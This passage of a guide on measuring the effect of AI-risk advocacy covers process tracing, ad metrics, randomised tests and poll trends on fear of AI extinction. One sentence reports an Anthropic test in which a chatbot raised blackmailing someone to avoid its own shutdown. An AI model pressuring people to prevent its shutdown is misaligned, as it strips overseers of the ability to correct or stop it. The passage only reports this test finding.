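Here pₒ is how often the coders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 95% of speeches but would agree on 90% by chance, κ is 0.5, so the category definitions probably need to be clearer.

The evaluator also has to compare the briefed lawmakers with similar ones who had no briefing. Suppose the share who mention loss of control rises from 2% to 14% among briefed lawmakers, and from 2% to 9% among unbriefed lawmakers of the same party who had previously spoken about AI equally often. The estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This may still be too high, since lawmakers who accept a briefing may be about to take up the subject anyway. If briefings took place at different times, the evaluator can check whether each lawmaker's mentions rise after their own briefing or everyone's rise at once after a big news story.

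Particular phrases can also help trace a briefing's influence. García Martínez recommends giving lawmakers memorable lines, such as "AI is grown, not built". If briefed lawmakers start using such a line and others don't, it probably came from the briefing. This doesn't show that the briefing changed their views, because they may have already agreed and just liked the phrase.

### Tracing a decision step by step

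When the outcome is a single decision, the evaluator can't average across many outcomes but can reconstruct how the decision was made and check how well each piece of evidence fits the competing explanations. Social scientists call this *process tracing*. It works best when the evaluator first looks for evidence that would rule out the campaign's influence.

In a hypothetical case, a parliamentary committee amends a technology bill to require AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A campaign that had briefed the committee's chair claims the credit. But the committee might have added this requirement anyway, because of officials' plans, news coverage or other lobbying.

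The evaluator starts with the draft of the bill from before the campaign first contacted the committee. If that draft contained the clause, the campaign couldn't have added it and the inquiry would be over. The clause is missing, so the evaluator estimates how likely each finding would be under each of the two explanations, and divides the first probability by the second.

| Finding | Probability if the campaign made the difference | Probability if the clause would have been added anyway | Ratio |
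|---|---|---|---|
| The early draft has no such clause | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| The clause uses the campaign's unusual definition of an incident | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A ministry plan from the previous year lists incident reporting as an option | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Minutes show that officials advised against the clause and the chair insisted, citing the briefing | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Most campaigns don't decide what goes into a law, so the evaluator gives the campaign's claim a 20% chance at the outset, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the four ratios gives

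1/4 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 2

or 2 to 1 in favour of the campaign, a probability of 67%. Starting from 10% would give 47%, and starting from 30% would give 77%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent, which is doubtful here. A chair who relied on the briefing in the meeting would probably take the definition from it too. If the evaluator therefore leaves out the definition, the probability falls to 50%. The evaluator could fairly conclude, with about 60% confidence, that the campaign got the clause into the bill.

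A thank-you letter from the chair would be weak evidence that the campaign's briefing was decisive. Lawmakers are polite, so the chair might send one 90% of the time if the briefing had been decisive and 80% of the time if it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Someone with no stake in the result should write down these probabilities before anyone looks at the evidence, so that the campaign doesn't give such a letter too much weight.

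## Measuring real campaigns and tracking public opinion

An evaluator can trace influence on a committee chair, but not on each of the millions of people a mass campaign reaches. The quickest and cheapest figures to collect are counts of views, clicks and shares. These show only what people did on a screen, so finding out whether anyone changed their mind requires a separate measurement.

### Views, clicks and shares

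View counts depend heavily on whose channel posts the video. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

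Paying established creators is the better way to reach people. But many SciShow viewers would have watched the new episode whatever its subject, so the size of its audience is poor evidence of interest in AI risk. The count also doesn't measure what viewers concluded. Hank Green, the show's co-creator, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and viewers who trust him may agree.

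Platforms set their own rules for what counts as a view, and a few seconds can be enough. The share of viewers who reach the main argument is more useful than the view count, and creators can usually look it up. Even that share partly depends on the title. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that performed poorly about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent its own shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title can't have improved the video's argument, but it may have attracted a different kind of viewer.

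Clicks require slightly more effort than views, but most people who click do nothing else. *Social Advertising Effectiveness in Driving Action* gives the full figures for a small Facebook campaign that invited people to request donation bags:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Times Facebook showed the advertisements | 23,905 |
| People reached | 21,054 |
| Clicks to the website | 787 |
| Requests for a bag | 28 |

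People clicked on the advertisements about 3.3% of the times they appeared, well above the Facebook average of 1.24% that the study cites. But there was only one request for every 750 people reached, and 28 requests are too few to tell which of the campaign's three advertisements worked best. An AI campaign could easily get enough clicks to compare its advertisements but too few letters to Congress to tell which advertisement prompted the most.

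Shares are even harder to interpret, because people also share things to mock them. A campaign can read a random sample of 100 posts that share its video and count how many agree with the video.

### The cost of changing a mind

Suppose a sponsored video costs $60,000 and gets a million views. In 30% of those views, someone watches it properly, and a randomised test with a follow-up finds that it shifts opinion by a lasting 2 percentage points. (All these figures are invented.) The number of people persuaded is

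views × share watched properly × lasting effect = 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 6,000

so each one costs $10. If the lasting effect is 4 points, the price falls to $5. If it is zero, the campaign has persuaded nobody and there is no price to quote, although the view count is exactly the same.

The calculation counts every view as a different person. If the million views come from 800,000 people, the campaign has persuaded about 4,800 of them, at $12.50 each. The $60,000 should also include staff time and the cost of any videos that failed, or the cost per person persuaded will be understated.

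The effect is usually the least certain figure. If the test gives an effect of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0 to 4 points, and the cost per person persuaded could be anything from $5 up, with no upper limit. The number of people persuaded per $1,000 is easier to report. In this example it is 100, with a range of 0 to 200.

Measuring a lasting effect of 2 points is expensive. A test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 10,100 people at the start, assuming a good baseline question and that 30% of people don't return for the follow-up. At $2.50 per interview, the two rounds cost roughly $43,000, nearly as much as the video. Such a test makes sense only if the result will guide many purchases. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on its programme for people who make videos and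 other media about AI safety, so it could test a few typical videos and use the results for the rest. A small group should use an effect measured in somebody else's test and say so.

A price of $10 would also deserve some suspicion, because Hewitt and colleagues used an estimate of $200 per additional vote for television advertising. Changing an opinion about AI is easier than changing a vote, but a price 20 times lower may mean that the advertisements affect paid survey participants much more than people watching at home. To find out, the campaign has to run its experiment where people normally see its advertisements.

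### Randomising advertisements by person

In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with the British branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group had scheduled talks in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. In the week before each talk, Facebook users living within 30 kilometres of the city, over 350,000 in total, saw one of six advertisements, chosen at random. The text either urged people to act or politely invited them, and the picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. The researchers counted clicks on a link to register interest in the talk.

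Urging people worked better than inviting them, and it worked best with the picture of a flood. The six advertisements crossed text with picture, so the researchers could see that the two reinforced each other. The effects were strongest in Birmingham and weakest in Cardiff, although Cardiff has the higher flood risk. Shreedhar suggests that people respond to a risk only if they know about it and connect it with climate change. That is a guess, since the study covered only three cities, but it is a good reason for an AI campaign not to assume that a town next to a data centre will respond most to a message about data centres.

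The main weakness is that the trial measured clicks. In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar says that it can't show whether people who clicked went to a talk. An organiser could find out by giving each advertisement its own registration link and checking names at the door. The trial also showed every user one of the advertisements, so it could compare the advertisements only with one another. In LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), Shreedhar concludes that "asking nicely backfires", but the trial showed only that the polite advertisement did worse than the urgent one, not that it did worse than no advertisement.

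Another difficulty affects almost every test of this sort. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that platforms don't show competing advertisements to similar people, even during a test. The platform's software predicts who will respond to each advertisement and shows it mostly to them. Suppose (with invented figures) that people under 40 click on any advertisement about AI 2% of the time and older people 1% of the time. If the platform shows an extinction advertisement to an audience that is 80% under 40, and a jobs advertisement to one that is 40% under 40, the click rates are

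extinction: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8%

jobs: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.4%

The extinction advertisement looks almost 30% better, although any given person is equally likely to click on either. A campaign that only wants cheap clicks from the same platform can still pick the extinction advertisement, but these figures don't show which argument works better, which a campaign might want to know when writing a speech, for example.

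A *lift test* avoids some of these problems. The platform randomly chooses which users can see the campaign's advertisement, then compares everyone who could see it, even those who never did, with everyone who couldn't. This measures the effect of running the advertisement on that platform, including the platform's choice of audience. The comparison is sound as long as the outcome is something both groups can do, such as answering a survey question or visiting a website.

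Attitudes are harder to follow over time, because platforms don't reveal who saw what. *The choice of message and messenger to drive behavior change*, a paper on wildfire risks, reports that the researchers could measure only clicks because Facebook's anonymised data prevented them from asking viewers about their attitudes later.

A campaign can recruit a list of people by post or email, ask them the main question, and, with their consent, give the platform the contact details of a random half so that it can show them the advertisement. A month later, the campaign surveys everyone on the list, whether or not they saw the advertisement. If the advertisement shifts viewers' answers by 3 points but only a quarter of the chosen half see it, the average effect in that half is 0.75 points, and the test needs about 25,000 people per group even with a good baseline question. If three-quarters see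 it, about 2,800 per group are enough. Heavy advertising to a short list is therefore much better than light advertising to a long one.

### Randomising by place

Some messages can't be aimed at individuals. Everyone on a street sees the same billboard, and people who watch a local television advertisement talk to neighbours who didn't. In these cases, a campaign can randomise whole towns. It puts similar towns in pairs, tosses a coin to decide which town in each pair gets the advertising, and afterwards compares the two sets of towns.

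The precision of such a test depends more on the number of towns than on the number of people. Suppose a campaign picks 40 towns and interviews 100 people in each. People in the same town tend to give slightly similar answers, and if the correlation between those answers is 0.02, the 4,000 interviews give only as much precision as about 1,340 independent ones. Before allowing for any gain from the pairing, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points, which is far more than most advertising achieves. With 20 interviews in each of 200 towns, it would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points.

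Records that cover everyone are often better than interviews. A petition site can count signatures by postcode, and a lawmaker's office may be willing to count letters. Such counts cost almost nothing per person, though the number of towns still limits their precision.

### AI advertising in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an obvious opportunity for such experiments. Shortly before election day, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in advertisements in four competitive House districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked Republican incumbents for voting in 2025 to block state AI regulations. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) calls the campaign one of a few key tests of how far anxiety about AI would sway voters.

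The group chose the districts because they were competitive, and the report mentions no similar districts held back for comparison, so the test was not an experiment. The supporting polls came from a firm hired by Tomorrow Together, and they measured which party voters trusted on AI, not the effect of the advertisements.

Four districts would also have been too few to detect the effect. At $200 per additional vote, $4 million buys 20,000 votes, or 5,000 per district. If 350,000 people vote in each, that is 1.4 percentage points. If local factors typically make a district's swing differ from the national one by 3 points (an assumed figure), the average swing across four districts has a standard error of 1.5 points, about as large as the effect. So even if all four incumbents had lost by more than other Republicans, the advertisements might not have been the reason. The group could have learned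 far more by withholding its online advertisements and leaflets from a random tenth of the voters on its lists.

Advertising by groups on the other side would be just as hard to interpret. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes an ad that a network of pro-AI political groups ran for a Texas candidate. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly, so his election result would show nothing about how voters respond to arguments for AI, even if researchers could isolate the ad's effect.

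After the election, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that advertisements made *with* AI, on any subject, had not swayed voters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements, over 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The only evidence that the advertisements failed is those defeats and the opinions of strategists. Democrats did well in general, so the same candidates might have lost by more without them. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of election advertisements *about* AI, so campaigners have learned very little about what works from the largest burst of political advertising on the subject so far.

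### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

Without experiments, campaigners often judge their progress by national opinion. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" alone isn't enough.

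| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which reports a sample of 300 people from Prolific. The first two rounds were part of the message tests from 2022 and 2023. The 2022 test had about 500 participants, some of them Dutch, and the 2023 test had about 350. The early part of the series is therefore less consistent than it looks.

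With 300 people in each of the last two surveys, the rise from 24% to 34% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rise among people like those surveyed was probably between 3 and 17 points. Awareness very likely went up, but the surveys are too small to show whether the rise was small or large. The Observatory also suggests that awareness is now rising faster, though it calls this conclusion speculative. If the latest survey took place ten months after the previous one, the rate went from about 0.45 points a month to 1 point a month, but that difference is only 1.2 standard errors.

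Prolific's members answer dozens of surveys a month, and more of those surveys may now be about AI. Some of the rise in Prolific samples could also come from members who learned about extinction risk by taking surveys.

Readers of an earlier post, Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, objected to its measure. They said that someone may know the arguments about AI but consider three other dangers more likely, and that two people who both list AI may disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause extinction. The author accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much, since few people have three other serious extinction worries. That is probably true of serious worries, but the question asks for three events, and nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic come to mind easily, so AI could enter the top three because people had become less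 afraid of a pandemic.

The measure is still useful because respondents aren't prompted to think of AI. The Observatory could improve it cheaply by recruiting 1,000 people for each survey and having someone who doesn't know which year an answer came from decide whether it counts as AI.

### Why another poll found no change

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked about the danger directly and found that opinion had hardly changed. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly the same share had said so in August 2025. The Hugging Face incident and most of the rise in the Observatory's series happened between the two polls.

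Both results can be right, because the Observatory's question measures how many people name AI unprompted, while the Reuters question measures how many accept the idea when a pollster suggests it. For example, 62 of 100 voters might agree in both years that AI could get out of control, with 24 of those 62 also naming AI unprompted in 2025 and 34 in 2026. The news would then have convinced no one new, but it would have made the danger easier to remember for ten people who already believed in it. The two polls also differ in their samples and dates, so this is only one possible explanation.

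People who think of AI unprompted may still not vote on it. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). But only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without doing so. About 2% therefore did both, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who put AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue.

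This is bad news for a campaign that hopes belief alone will create political pressure, and a reason to track several outcomes. A campaign that followed only the Reuters question would think nothing had changed since 2025, while one that followed only the Observatory's would think the public was rapidly coming to agree with it.

### Joining different surveys into one trend

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%, and links this fall to the Seismic Foundation. That is hard to reconcile with *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, in which the foundation's own researchers described such concern as "holding steady" at around 60%. A fall of 31 points would be one of the largest shifts in any opinion about AI, so it would be worth finding the wording and sample behind the 67% and 36% figures before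 repeating the claim.

The claim of stability isn't based on a proper trend either. The paper supports it with a British government survey from 2023 and the foundation's own 2025 survey of five countries. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their results could be similar by coincidence.

One can easily produce almost any trend this way. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) and Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* report two questions from the August 2025 survey. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports an earlier version, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

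| Date | Respondents | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Americans | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| August 2025 | Adults | AI will have unpredictable consequences that people can't control | 67% |
| August 2025 | Adults | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
| June 2026 | Registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
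| October 2026 | Adults | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

Someone who wanted to show that warnings had failed could compare the 67% from August 2025 with the 33% from October 2026 and report that fear of AI had halved. The comparison would look careful because Ipsos ran both polls using the same panel. Someone who wanted to show success could compare the 27% from June with the 62% from October and report that fear had more than doubled in four months.

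Comparing 58% in August 2025 with 62% in October 2026 would be misleading. The questions are nearly identical, but the first figure covers all adults and the second covers registered voters. Among registered voters, the figure was already about 62% in 2025, so the apparent 4-point rise would come entirely from the change in the group surveyed.

To measure a real trend, pollsters need to ask the same population the same question, in the same position, by the same method. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, meets this standard. The centre surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and about as many in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, an increase of about six standard errors, while views of AI in general held steady. Both results come from the same two surveys,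 so a change in the sample can't easily explain why only opposition to data centres rose.

Small changes in poll results need more caution, even when the question stays the same. In September 2026, 39% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that this was the highest share since the question began in March. If the August poll had about as many respondents as September's 1,277, the three-point rise has a standard error of 1.9 points, so opinion may not have changed.

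### Deciding who caused a change

Suppose a campaign has sound trend data, and concern rises by 10 points in the year it spends $1 million. In 2026, other possible causes of such a rise included the Hugging Face incident, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, company leaders' calls for a slowdown, new AI products and thousands of news stories. The Observatory tentatively attributes increased awareness to faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents. This is plausible, but the series would look the same if sponsored videos had caused half of the rise.

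The opposite inference has the same flaw. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass mobilisation, so the warnings don't work. But nobody knows how many people would have mobilised without them.

Research on climate protests shows that trends can be misleading. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes an experiment with 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. The researchers drew the articles at random from two years of mainstream coverage, giving more weight to those with more readers. About 26 people read each article, and the researchers compared all 2,573 readers with 649 people who read nothing.

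Reading an article raised the share who named the environment as a top national problem by 13 points, from 13%, and support for environmental policies by 3 points, from 47%. It lowered the share who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5 points, from 54%. It had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do. Over the same two years, national opinion moved against environmental policies. Someone who looked only at the polls could have blamed the protesters for this decline, although news coverage of the protests had, if anything, slightly slowed it.

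The experiment doesn't show the protests' total effect, because it measured only the effect of reading one article, immediately afterwards. That effect may build up as people read more, or it may fade, which is especially likely for a rise in salience. AI campaigners could use the same method by drawing 100 articles at random from coverage of their own reports and protests. They could then test whether the publicity they get helps them, rather than testing only the message they want to send.

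Researchers can rule out some other causes by comparing the trend in a city where a campaign advertises with the trend in a similar city where it doesn't. This assumes that concern would have risen equally in both cities without the campaign, which is easier to believe if it did so in earlier years. Chance is also a serious problem. If 1,000 people answer each of the four surveys, one before and one after the campaign in each city, the standard error is 3 points, so a campaign with an estimated effect of 2 points could have had no effect or an effect of 8 points.

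National news reaches nearly everyone, so researchers have hardly anyone unexposed to compare them with. In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and many of the rest had probably heard about it from someone else. But if a pollster interviews people over six days and a big story breaks on the third evening, those interviewed before it broke can serve as the control group. People who answer quickly may differ from those who need reminders, so the pollster should invite a new random batch each day and compare the batches.

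Daily records are even more useful. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then jumped when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Because the jump was so sudden, the coverage probably caused it, though people who search for a topic don't necessarily support a law. A campaign can look for similar jumps in its own records. If a petition normally gets 50 signatures a day, but gets 650 on the day a sponsored video appears and 250 the day after, the video probably brought in about 800 extra signatures. If the video cost $60,000, that is $75 per extra signature.

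Some other event on the same day could still explain one such jump, but a campaign with many videos can rule this out by randomising their release dates. With twelve videos and 24 weeks, it would pick twelve weeks at random, release one video in each, and compare the number of signatures in those weeks with the number in the others. The campaign has to keep to the chosen weeks. If it moves a video to coincide with a big news story, the video may reach more people, but the campaign can no longer separate the video's effect from that of the news.
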